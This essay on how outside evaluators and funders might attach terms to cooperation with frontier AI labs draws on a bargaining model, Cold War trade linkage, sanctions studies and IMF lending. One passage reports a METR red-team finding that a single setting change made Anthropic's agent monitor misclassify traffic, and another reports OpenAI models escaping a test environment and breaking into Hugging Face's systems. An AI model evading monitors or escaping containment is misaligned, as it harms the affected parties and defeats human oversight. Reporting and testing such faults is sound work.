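# Conditional engagement with frontier AI labs: when outside researchers and funders gain leverage by attaching terms to their cooperation

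## What outsiders can offer labs, and how attaching terms is supposed to work

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many of the people who study the dangers of these models, or fund that work, are outside the labs, at nonprofit evaluators, universities, government institutes and philanthropic foundations. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted to an online forum in 2026, names dozens of these outsiders, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and the grantmakers Coefficient Giving and Longview.

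Some of these outsiders provide things the labs find useful. Conditional engagement means cooperating with another party only while it meets stated terms, and saying so in advance. For example, an evaluator might tell a lab that it will test the next model only if it can publish its findings. A more ambitious evaluator might agree to test the model only if the lab promises to delay release until it has fixed any serious fault.

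Labs enter these negotiations from a strong position. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that evaluators need both access to the models and the developers' permission, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by offering or withholding something it values, so whether outsiders have any depends on how much a lab would lose without their cooperation.

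### Evaluations, data, money and endorsement

Outsiders' most substantial contribution is evaluation, in which an organisation separate from the lab tests its models or reviews its safety practices. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), rigorous outside scrutiny can help a developer find faults before they become costly incidents, win over hesitant business customers and government agencies, produce evidence for use in court, and stand out in competitive procurement. Outside testing has already uncovered such a fault at Anthropic. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, which made monitoring of that traffic much less likely (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments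 for Frontier AI*, 2026). Missing a fault can delay a lab's own work. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said the incident had slowed its model development for a time.

Labs also have public accountability as a motive for working with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read the confidential material and publish its conclusions. The law is also starting to create demand for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois enacted a statute in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Such a requirement makes it harder for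 labs to do without evaluators as a group, but it doesn't give any particular evaluator leverage over a lab.

Replaceability is how easily the target of a condition can get the same benefit from someone else, or do without it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's. Commercial firms are also entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Charnock and colleagues count relatively few organisations as qualified for the deepest reviews. Replaceability also depends on what the lab wants. A large consultancy may be enough for competent testing, but it is a weaker substitute if the lab wants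 testers whose verdict sceptics will believe. This is a particular concern with Accenture, which was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

The data outsiders can offer is mainly benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with scored answers) and tasks on which a lab can train a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists public benchmarks, along with rivals and the press, among the outside signals that developers follow. *Model access for third-parties* suggests that outside groups whose work the labs neglect, such as policy analysis or conceptual research, should build tests and training tasks in those fields and let the labs compete to do well on them. A lab can write or buy routine material itself, so supplying it gives an outsider little leverage. Problems that only a handful of specialists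 can write give more. Attaching terms to data is also difficult because the supplier can't take it back once the lab has a copy.

Money is the easiest of the four to replace. A philanthropic grant can matter a great deal to a young research organisation, but the largest labs have outgrown grants. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator but about 7% of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity. Funders probably have more influence through the groups they support. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they assess pay them. An evaluator with its own donors can more easily give up a contract.

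An outsider can endorse a lab by signing a statement in favour of its safety policy, praising the policy in public, or letting the lab cite their name when it releases a model. Labs have reason to want such endorsements. In polls that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans would entrust the design of AI guardrails to independent subject-matter experts, and 86% favour mandatory independent safety standards even if they slow development. These polls measure regard for independent experts in general and don't show that one expert's approval influences customers or legislators.

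Endorsement is scarce in the sense that a lab can't supply its own independent approval, though it can ask another outsider for it. A lab can also take credit for outside scrutiny without anyone's explicit endorsement. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents labs publish about a new model's behaviour and risks, sometimes mention third-party evaluators without naming them. Endorsement is where outsiders have most to fear from safety-washing, the use of safety work or outside approval to look safer than one is. An evaluation carries some endorsement whether or not the evaluator intends it, because submitting to credible scrutiny improves a lab's reputation. When an evaluator leaves, the lab therefore loses some endorsement as well as test results.

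### Helping freely, helping on terms, and refusing

Foreign-policy scholars have the most developed vocabulary for these choices. *Terms of Engagement* (Haass and O'Sullivan, 2000), which is about how the United States should deal with hostile governments, calls engagement conditional when it is a negotiated series of exchanges, and unconditional when one side changes its policy without explicitly expecting anything in return. Refusal, the counterpart of isolating a country, is a third policy, and in the strict sense it includes no offer to resume cooperation if the other side changes. A boycott that names the change that would end it is therefore a form of conditional engagement.

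One argument for helping labs unconditionally is that the help is useful by itself. A lab that learns of a gap in its monitoring can fix it whether or not it has promised anything else. Another argument is that outsiders depend on the labs' goodwill. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, participants argued over whether METR should disclose what special access it had to models. One wanted outside access to be "as cheap and riskless as possible for the labs", since outsiders currently have nothing but goodwill to rely on. Another replied that safety groups were making the labs' arguments for them. Bargaining may also be impossible. Brookings' *Engaging Problem Countries* gives two situations where it is: nobody outside can tell who in the target country has the power to keep a promise, or the real aim is a change of regime, which no government will agree to. An outsider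 who thinks a lab should not exist is in the second situation and has no terms to offer it.

Outsiders who attach terms might get something extra in return for the same help. Haass and O'Sullivan conclude from past attempts that modest demands work best, meaning demands that the target does not see as a threat to its survival. They prefer benefits that continue for as long as the relationship does, because a one-off transfer invites the recipient to demand more for its next concession. By that standard, an evaluator who returns for every new model is better placed than a donor who gives once. Haass and O'Sullivan also report a worry about moral hazard, which is that others may misbehave so that they can later be rewarded for improving.

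Those who refuse altogether believe that the help itself does harm. Haass and O'Sullivan concede that almost any economic incentive gives a regime foreign exchange, which frees its other reserves for whatever it likes. The similar worry about labs is that one spared some of its safety work will put the freed staff and money into building stronger models faster. Refusal can also rest on principle. The Reagan administration's "constructive engagement" with apartheid South Africa lost its domestic support in the 1980s largely because many Americans found it abhorrent, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over the president's veto. Those who refuse to cooperate with a lab can still study it. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, observed that researchers can test public products adversarially without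 special access, although full assurance will often require the developer's collaboration.

### Terms about the cooperation and terms about conduct

A demand for access to a model concerns the terms of the cooperation itself, unlike a demand to delay the model's release. Such terms include what the outsider may see, whether it may publish, who pays it, and what legal protection it has. Charnock and colleagues propose settling these matters in a written agreement before an assessment begins, covering access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protections. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has proposed similar minimum operating conditions, including rules on model access, on pay that depends on the result, and on when an evaluator should step aside.

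Terms about conduct cover how the lab runs its business. They might require the lab to protect its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, keep a dangerous capability out of a product, or delay a release. A researcher who withholds a dataset until a lab improves its security is using what diplomats call linkage, which means tying progress on one issue to the other side's behaviour on a different one.

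Terms about cooperation are usually easier for the lab to accept. Charnock and colleagues list leaked trade secrets, embarrassing or legally awkward findings, and staff time as drawbacks for the lab, but delaying a major release could plausibly hurt it much more. An evaluator denied the access it needs can also credibly threaten to leave, because it has little useful work to lose. The threat is less credible when an evaluator with excellent access objects to a release date, because the lab knows the evaluator would be giving up valuable work.

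Terms about the cooperation are sometimes close to terms about the lab's conduct. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a lab publish which of an evaluator's recommendations it intends to adopt and how it plans to adopt them. This is a term about the cooperation because the lab can still choose to adopt none, whereas a duty to carry out the recommendations would be a term about conduct. Terms about the cooperation can also make terms about conduct more practical. The same paper suggests that evaluators inside a lab, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI took up in autumn 2026, could one day check whether the lab is keeping a promise to slow down.

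### A simple bargaining model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let B be the value of the outsiders' cooperation to the lab and r the share of that value the lab could replace. If the outsiders withdraw, the lab loses (1 − r)B. Let p be the chance, as the lab sees it, that the outsiders withdraw if it refuses their terms, and q the chance that they cooperate if it complies. Let C be the value the lab gives up by complying.

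A lab that complies gets the cooperation with probability q. A lab that refuses keeps it anyway with probability 1 − p. Complying therefore improves its chances by q − (1 − p), or q + p − 1, and the lab complies when

(q + p − 1)(1 − r)B > C.

With B at $10 million and p at 0.5, the most expensive terms the lab would accept come out as follows.

| Replaceable share (r) | Chance of cooperation after compliance (q) | Value at stake, (1 − r)B | Improvement in chances, q + p − 1 | Highest acceptable cost |
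|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | $4 million | 0.5 | $2 million |
| 0.2 | 1 | $8 million | 0.5 | $4 million |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | $4 million | 0.3 | $1.2 million |

Cutting the replaceable share from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles what the outsiders can ask for. They might manage this by offering something rarer, or by persuading likely substitutes to insist on the same terms. In the last row, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 reduces the outsiders' bargaining power by two-fifths, even though their threat to withdraw is just as strong as before.

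The formula also covers the other two policies. Under unconditional cooperation, p is 0 and q is 1, and under refusal, p is 1 and q is 0. In both cases q + p − 1 is zero because nothing the lab does affects whether it gets the help, so it has no reason to accept even light terms. Either policy may still be right for other reasons.

The probability p measures how credible the threat is, meaning how confident the target is that it will be carried out even though doing so would hurt whoever made it. The probability q measures assurance, the target's confidence that it will get the promised cooperation if it meets the terms. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War thinking about bargaining, insisted in 1966 that a threat needs both. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the listener believes that stopping will keep him safe.

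Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested the idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had made further demands. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they found both China's threat and its assurance credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, while a record of having kept the earlier deal made the assurance more credible. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, describes the same dilemma in real disputes over nuclear weapons with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

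The logic of assurance still seems to apply to labs, although members of the public imagining a military crisis differ greatly from executives negotiating with a nonprofit, and withholding help is milder than using force. Outsiders are rarely powerful enough to frighten a lab as a strong state frightens a weak one. A lab is more likely to worry that each concession will bring a new demand, or that the group it satisfies cannot speak for the others, who will go on criticising it.

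The outsiders have a calculation of their own. Let s be the chance that the lab complies and G the gain in safety if it does. Let w be the chance that the outsiders really do withdraw after a refusal, and L the safety value lost when they do. Compared with helping unconditionally, a condition is worth setting when

sG > (1 − s)wL.

Suppose G = 10, L = 2 and w = 1. If s, the chance of compliance, is 0.2, the expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 1.6, so the condition is worth setting. If s is 0.1, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 1.8, so the outsiders would do better to help without conditions. The break-even chance is one in six. A condition that will probably fail can therefore be worth setting if success would achieve much more than the ordinary help does. But a bigger demand isn't always better, because it tends to raise C along with G, which lowers s.

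The two halves of the model conflict. Outsiders would like the lab to expect them to withdraw (a high p) when they don't intend to (a low w). The lab can see this. Once it has refused, the outsiders gain nothing by withdrawing and lose L, so a lab that thinks only about the present negotiation should treat the threat as a bluff.

The model leaves out reputation, which is usually what makes a threat to withdraw credible. An outsider who withdraws today loses L but may be believed next time, by this lab and by others. Reputation matters to labs too, since a lab that gives way may expect further demands, and may resist even a condition that is easy to meet for that reason alone. The model also assumes a single negotiation, whereas evaluators and labs deal with each other again over every major AI model. Repeated dealings let outsiders help in stages and stop if the lab breaks its word. They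 also let the lab punish a difficult evaluator later by giving it less access to the next AI model.

Finally, the model leaves out that outsiders cannot check some terms. It has a lab either comply, at cost C, or refuse. If outsiders can't observe the conduct they asked for, the lab can instead agree and then do little, which avoids most of C. The outsiders would record a success and keep helping, and G would be close to zero. An evaluator can tell whether it received the files it asked for and whether its report was published unaltered. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a lab has tightened its internal security, or whether it would have delayed the release anyway.

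## Trade tied to human rights: the Soviet Union in the 1970s and China in 1993 and 1994

The United States has twice made ordinary trade with a communist power depend on how its government treated its citizens. The Soviet case is especially useful for judging such conditions because the records include minutes of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in which Soviet leaders discuss an American demand and decide how much of it to meet.

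### Kissinger's linkage and the Soviet exit tax

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, adopted a policy of linkage towards Moscow. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, they first tied better relations to a settlement in the Middle East, Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and talks on limiting nuclear arms. Kissinger worked mostly through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, which left him free to decide how much Soviet cooperation was enough. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, cites reports that Nixon began sending messages to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in early 1971, soon after riots over food prices in Poland. In them, Nixon reportedly suggested that the United States might help the Soviet economy in return for concessions on Vietnam and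 arms.

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. It promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, which means the normal tariffs that the United States charges most of its trading partners. Congress had to approve the change, which gave Senator Henry Jackson a chance to link trade to the right to emigrate from the Soviet Union. Kissinger's linkage had concerned Soviet conduct abroad rather than at home.

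Moscow had just given Senator Henry Jackson a grievance by imposing a tax, on 3 August 1972, on educated people who wished to emigrate, nearly all of them Jews. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* lists rates of 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, depending on the diploma, and more for higher degrees. A young engineer earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, so the tax came to between three and ten years' pay. Freedman suggests that possible motives included placating Arab governments, raising money for Western technology and keeping scientists at home.

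Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government-backed credits to any communist country that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal sum for it. Jackson announced the idea in September 1972 and introduced the amendment on 16 March 1973, with the support of about three-quarters of the Senate.

The Politburo met four days later. Brezhnev complained that the tax was endangering his planned visit to Washington, and read out how much it had raised. It had brought in about 4.4 million roubles from 912 emigrants with higher education in 1972, and about 1.6 million from another 393 in the first two months of 1973. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told him that officials had stopped collecting the tax that Monday. Brezhnev wanted the law to stay on the books and no instructions to be put in writing, in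 case officials let slip that the change was tactical.

The Soviet government then told Washington in two messages that emigrants would pay only the ordinary fees, with no time limit on this exemption. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on a White House meeting of 19 April 1973 quotes from a tape on which Kissinger reads the messages to American Jewish leaders. Kissinger said the administration had already used the trade legislation "effectively to get the head tax repealed". He was arguing against Jackson's amendment at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the pressure had achieved.

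The threat was only part of the cause. According to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, Brezhnev had never fully supported the tax, and the minutes show that the KGB, on instructions given the previous November and December, had let two groups of 600 people leave without paying. But those exemptions came after Jackson had announced his plan, and the amendment is listed in the minutes as a reason to act. In the bargaining model's terms, Moscow gave up very little by complying, and a Senate majority made the threat credible.

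Jackson kept his amendment despite the suspension of the tax. *Jackson to Stand Firm on Amendment Despite Brezhnev*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report, quotes his complaint about those whom the suspension had satisfied: "They assumed that the tax is the only problem." Jackson was consistent, since he had asked for free emigration from the start. But to Moscow it could easily have looked as though the concession had gained nothing, and that kind of experience weakens a government's assurance that concessions will be rewarded.

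### The private understandings of 1974 and their collapse

Kissinger, by then secretary of state, spent much of 1974 carrying proposals between Jackson and the Soviet government. This led to an exchange of letters on 18 October, which the Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson's *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974) made public the same day. Kissinger's letter passed on Soviet assurances that Moscow would not punish people for applying to leave, would process applications in order and without discrimination, and would keep the exit tax suspended. The letter also stated an American assumption that emigration would rise from its 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants.

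Jackson's reply was more exact. It set 60,000 visas a year, about 70% above the 1973 figure, as "a minimum standard of initial compliance". It also said that people who had held secret information should be free to emigrate within three years of last seeing it. In return, Jackson would let the president waive the trade restrictions. The 60,000 figure appeared only in Jackson's letter, and no Soviet official had signed either letter.

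On 26 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter rejecting this account of what Moscow had agreed to. Kissinger did not show it to Congress, but the Soviet news agency published it on 18 December, while Congress was finishing the trade bill. This created a legal problem as well as a political one, because a president who wanted to use the waiver had to tell Congress he had received assurances about emigration, and Moscow was now publicly denying it had given any.

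By then Congress had also reduced the reward. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had amended a separate bill on the Export-Import Bank, the government agency that finances American exports. His amendment capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. Soviet leaders had hoped for far more. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* puts their expectation at some $8 billion, and the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* at up to $40 billion.

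In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974), Dobrynin reports telling Kissinger at breakfast on 18 December that the cap left the Soviet Union worse off than in 1972, when it could borrow without any special limit. By his account, Kissinger telephoned his deputy to ask whether this was true, shouted at him for not having said so earlier, and then admitted that the administration had concentrated on Jackson's bill and neglected the one on credits. Dobrynin was writing for his superiors and had an interest in appearing firm, but the record explains how Washington shrank its own offer during a negotiation.

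President Gerald Ford signed the Trade Act, which included the Jackson-Vanik amendment, on 3 January 1975. On 14 January, Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the trade agreement into force on these terms.

The participants disagreed about which American law was to blame. In JTA's *Kissinger*, the secretary of state blames Congress for openly linking trade and emigration, and says this deprived the United States of its economic levers while other industrial countries supplied the credit and technology instead. In JTA's *Jackson*, both sponsors of the amendment blame the credit cap, and Jackson says emigration "doesn't loom that large compared with credits". More than 100 Soviet Jews agreed with the sponsors in an open letter. Another of Dobrynin's records, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, suggests that both laws mattered. In January 1975 Kissinger told Dobrynin of a proposal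 to raise the cap to $1 billion, and Dobrynin confirmed that this would not satisfy Moscow if the other discriminatory provisions stayed.

Jackson could promise a waiver, but not that another senator would leave the credits intact. Outside groups bargaining with a lab have the same problem when one of them offers cooperation that the others have not agreed to provide.

### Jewish emigration from 1972 to 1989

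The yearly figures come from Tolts (2021), in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. They combine emigrants to Israel with those who went elsewhere, and include non-Jewish relatives.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Year | Emigrants (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 31.65 | 1981 | 9.5 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1982 | 2.7 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1983 | 1.3 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1984 | 0.85 |
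| 1976 | 14.3 | 1985 | 1.15 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 1989 | 68.9 |

The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, counted a slightly higher total of 71,196 emigrants for 1989, according to JTA's *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*.

The timing only partly supports Kissinger's view that the amendment caused the mid-1970s fall in emigration. Emigration dropped by about 14,000 in 1974, before the amendment became law, and by about 7,000 in 1975. Moscow may have been reacting in advance, since the House of Representatives had passed its version in December 1973, but Soviet leaders could still win a trade agreement during 1974, which gave them a reason to keep emigration up.

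Freedman gives a more general foreign-policy explanation, that Moscow let people emigrate when it wanted something from the United States. His evidence includes the last months of 1971, when emigration rose from about 200 a month to 3,000 by December. Kissinger's surprise visit to China had just raised the prospect of an alliance against the Soviet Union. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* extends the argument to 1978 and 1979, and to the period from 1989 to 1991, when Moscow was again seeking American trade. On this view, the amendment was a standing offer that Moscow accepted whenever it needed the reward.

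Soviet Jewish emigration had already begun to decline when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Many observers attribute the collapse after 1979 to the quarrel over the invasion, as JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* notes. But JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* describes an analysis by the National Conference which concluded that top Soviet officials had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979. They could have done so out of disappointment with Washington, because the record emigration of 1979 had not brought a waiver.

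Salitan (1989) argues in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union* that Western observers exaggerated their own influence. On this account, Soviet leaders used emigration to manage problems at home. In the 1970s the departure of well-educated Jews opened up jobs that other nationalities were competing for. In the early 1980s the government worried more about labour shortages and stopped letting people go. Mikhail Gorbachev then reversed the policy as part of his reforms, starting with people whose earlier applications had been refused. They made up about 77% of the Jewish emigrants of 1987.

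Salitan's best evidence is a comparison with ethnic Germans, the only other large group Moscow allowed to leave. German emigration fell from 9,704 in 1976 to 7,226 in 1979, even though relations with West Germany improved in the late 1970s. Over the same years, Jewish emigration more than tripled while relations with the United States got worse. In the first nine months of 1988, over 30,000 Germans left but only about 11,500 Jews did, although Moscow had at least as much to gain from trade with the United States as with West Germany.

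This comparison is strong evidence against treating emigration as a simple gauge of diplomatic relations. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Moscow sometimes used emigration to win goodwill, since a government may try hardest to please when relations are poor. Salitan also wrote before the Politburo minutes came out. The minutes show that Soviet leaders treated the exit tax as an obstacle to trade, but contain much less about how they set the total number of visas.

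The amendment was in force both in 1984, when fewer than 1,000 people emigrated, and in 1989, when about 69,000 did, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. It probably gave Moscow an extra reason to allow emigration when domestic policy permitted it. Other pressures also encouraged Moscow to let people leave, including the refusal of some Western scientists to work with Soviet institutions. The suspension of the exit tax is the only concession that the documents closely link to the threat.

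### China's trade status in 1993 and 1994

The Jackson-Vanik amendment also covered China, which had received a yearly waiver since 1980. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress tried repeatedly to attach human-rights terms to the renewal, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed their bills. Bill Clinton attacked Bush's policy during the 1992 campaign. On 28 May 1993 he extended the waiver for a year and set terms for the next one in *Executive Order 12850* (American Presidency Project). In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993), Clinton describes the core of the policy as "a resolute insistence upon significant progress on human rights".

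The order made two of its demands absolute. Renewal had to promote free emigration, and China had to honour a 1992 agreement to keep prison-made goods out of American shops. The order also asked for "overall significant progress" on five other matters: taking steps towards observing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, releasing and accounting for people imprisoned for peacefully expressing their beliefs, treating prisoners humanely and admitting outside inspectors, protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, and allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts. It did not say how many releases would count as significant, so each side could interpret the standard as it liked.

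If Clinton had carried out the threat, Chinese goods would have faced the very high American tariffs of 1930. This would have hurt China badly, but also American importers, and Beijing could have retaliated against American exporters. *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured trade with China, estimates that two-way trade grew from $6.3 billion in 1984 to $40 billion in 1993, including $8.7 billion of American exports. European and Japanese firms were ready to take any orders for aircraft or telephone equipment that American firms lost.

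Hundreds of American companies and trade associations lobbied for renewal of China's trade status, and the Chinese government encouraged them by signing large contracts with American firms. Officials in Clinton's economic departments also made their doubts about the policy known. Chinese leaders could therefore read in the newspapers that the president would face strong opposition at home if he carried out his threat.

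When Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994, he found that the threat now had little influence. Shortly before he arrived, Chinese police detained several dissidents, including Wei Jingsheng, the country's best-known democracy campaigner. Premier Li Peng told Christopher that China would never accept the American idea of human rights, and American businesspeople in Beijing criticised the policy to him directly.

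China met some of the terms. In his May 1994 statement, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, Clinton said that China had resolved the outstanding emigration cases, agreed on how to handle disputes over prison labour, and declared that it would adhere to the Universal Declaration. He also said that China had not met all the requirements and that serious abuses continued, including the detention of peaceful critics and the repression of Tibet's traditions. He renewed China's trade status anyway and ended the link between it and human rights. The sanctions that remained were minor, and the main new one was a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

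China's concessions followed much the same pattern as the Soviet ones. Beijing gave way on matters of little importance to it, including a few emigration cases and a procedure for inspecting prisons. It refused demands that affected its hold on power, such as freeing the organisers of political opposition, and even a fully credible threat might have failed on those points. Clinton retreated partly because of business lobbying and partly because his administration wanted Chinese help over North Korea's nuclear programme. But the lobbying meant that Beijing didn't need to find out how serious he was.

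The damage could extend to later threats. Before the decision, GAO's *International Trade*, a report by Congress's audit office, warned that nobody could predict how renewal without clear progress would affect the credibility of future American initiatives. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* records that neither chamber passed legislation on the trade status in the four years after the decision, and that members turned to narrower sanctions on particular Chinese activities. These sanctions hurt China less but also cost Americans less, so Beijing had more reason to believe the United States would impose them.

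Clinton's threat to restrict trade with China was weak because the people who would have lost money if he carried it out were free to campaign against it. Outside evaluators who threaten to stop working with a lab could face the same problem if some of them depend on its contracts and say publicly that stopping would be a mistake.

### How often sanctions work

Two cases can't show how often such conditions succeed. The best-known attempt to count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covers 115 uses of economic sanctions since 1914. It gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the product is 9 or more. By this standard, 40 cases succeeded, or about 35%.

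Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five as successes. He argued that force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others, the target had never made the concession in eight, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were too unclear to judge. That leaves five successes in 115 cases, or just over 4%.

Much of the gap exists because the studies asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a major political goal without military force. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted cases in which sanctions made a real contribution alongside other pressure, and Elliott defended that approach in a reply the following year. The broader definition is more relevant to someone deciding whether to add a condition to existing pressure, but it relies more on the researchers' judgement about what caused the result.

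Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) raised a problem that affects both counts. A target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in under threat and avoid the sanctions, so its case never enters a list of imposed sanctions. The list is left mostly with targets that had already decided they could withstand sanctions. Drezner found that American disputes that ended at the threat stage brought larger concessions than those that went on to sanctions.

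To see how large the bias could be, suppose governments make 100 threats. Forty targets give way immediately and 60 refuse. The governments back down against 20 of those 60 and impose sanctions on the other 40, and 10 of the sanctioned targets eventually concede.

| Cases the researcher counts | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only imposed sanctions | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| All threats | 50 | 100 | 50% |
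| All threats except those the sender dropped | 50 | 80 | 62.5% |

A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions reports half the true success rate. The last row shows that leaving out the bluffs overstates the rate. Counting threats also makes causation harder to judge. If 15 of the 40 early concessions would have happened without any threat, the threats caused only 35 successes in 100 attempts.

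Both omissions appear in this section's cases. A list of imposed sanctions would include the trade restrictions of 1975 and the disappointing years that followed. It would miss the suspension of the exit tax in 1973, which Jackson's threat achieved before the threat became law. It would also miss Clinton's failure in 1994, because he imposed none of the tariffs he had threatened.

Newer research has not settled on a single success rate. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 cases and reports a success rate of 34%, almost the same as before. About half of the attempts at modest policy changes succeeded, compared with only about three in ten attempts at regime change. This agrees with Haass and O'Sullivan's advice to ask for little, though governments may also choose modest demands in the disputes they expect to win. To address the selection problem, Clifton Morgan,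 Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published a dataset in 2014 of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that were never carried out. In the *Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr and colleagues, 2020), which covers sanctions from 1950 to 2016, the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

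## Loans and membership on conditions: the World Bank, the IMF and the European Union

Trade sanctions punish a government for refusing a demand. International lenders and the European Union (EU) have relied more on rewards, offering loans or membership to governments that agree to reform. But a government that already has the reward may have little reason to keep its promises.

### How a conditional loan works

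The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are struggling to pay for imports and repay foreign debts, and the World Bank lends for development. In 1980 the Bank began making structural adjustment loans, which gave governments money for their general budgets in return for changes in economic policy, such as lower tariffs or the sale of state companies.

According to the IMF, a borrowing government usually sets out its plans in a letter of intent. It may have to take steps called prior actions before the IMF approves any money. Other conditions are numerical limits, such as a ceiling on government borrowing, or reforms that are harder to measure, such as better tax administration. The IMF pays in instalments and reviews progress along the way. If the government breaches a numerical limit, the IMF's board can grant a waiver when it believes the programme will still succeed,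 perhaps because the breach was small or the government is already correcting it. Without a waiver, the IMF delays the next instalment.

Lenders pay in instalments to preserve their leverage, but that leverage shrinks with each payment. If a lender pays $300 million in three equal parts, the borrower has $200 million left to lose after the first payment, $100 million after the second and nothing after the third.

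### What predicted whether reforms succeeded

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, tested whether the Bank's own efforts made reform more likely. They began with 272 adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had political data for 220 programmes in 67 countries. They measured success using ratings from the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than to its managers. The evaluators judged whether a reform had achieved its larger purpose, since a government can meet a list of minor conditions without changing much. The ratings seem to reflect real differences in outcomes, since inflation fell by about 33 percentage points more in the successful cases than in the failures over the period up to three years after a programme closed.

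For 182 of the loans, Dollar and Svensson also had nearly complete data on the Bank's work.

| Average or share | 117 successful programmes | 65 failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

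Elected and politically stable governments did better, while long-serving leaders and ethnically very divided countries did worse. In the statistical model, a recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had already ruled for 13 years. The political variables alone predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, a useful but not huge improvement over the roughly 64% achieved by predicting success every time.

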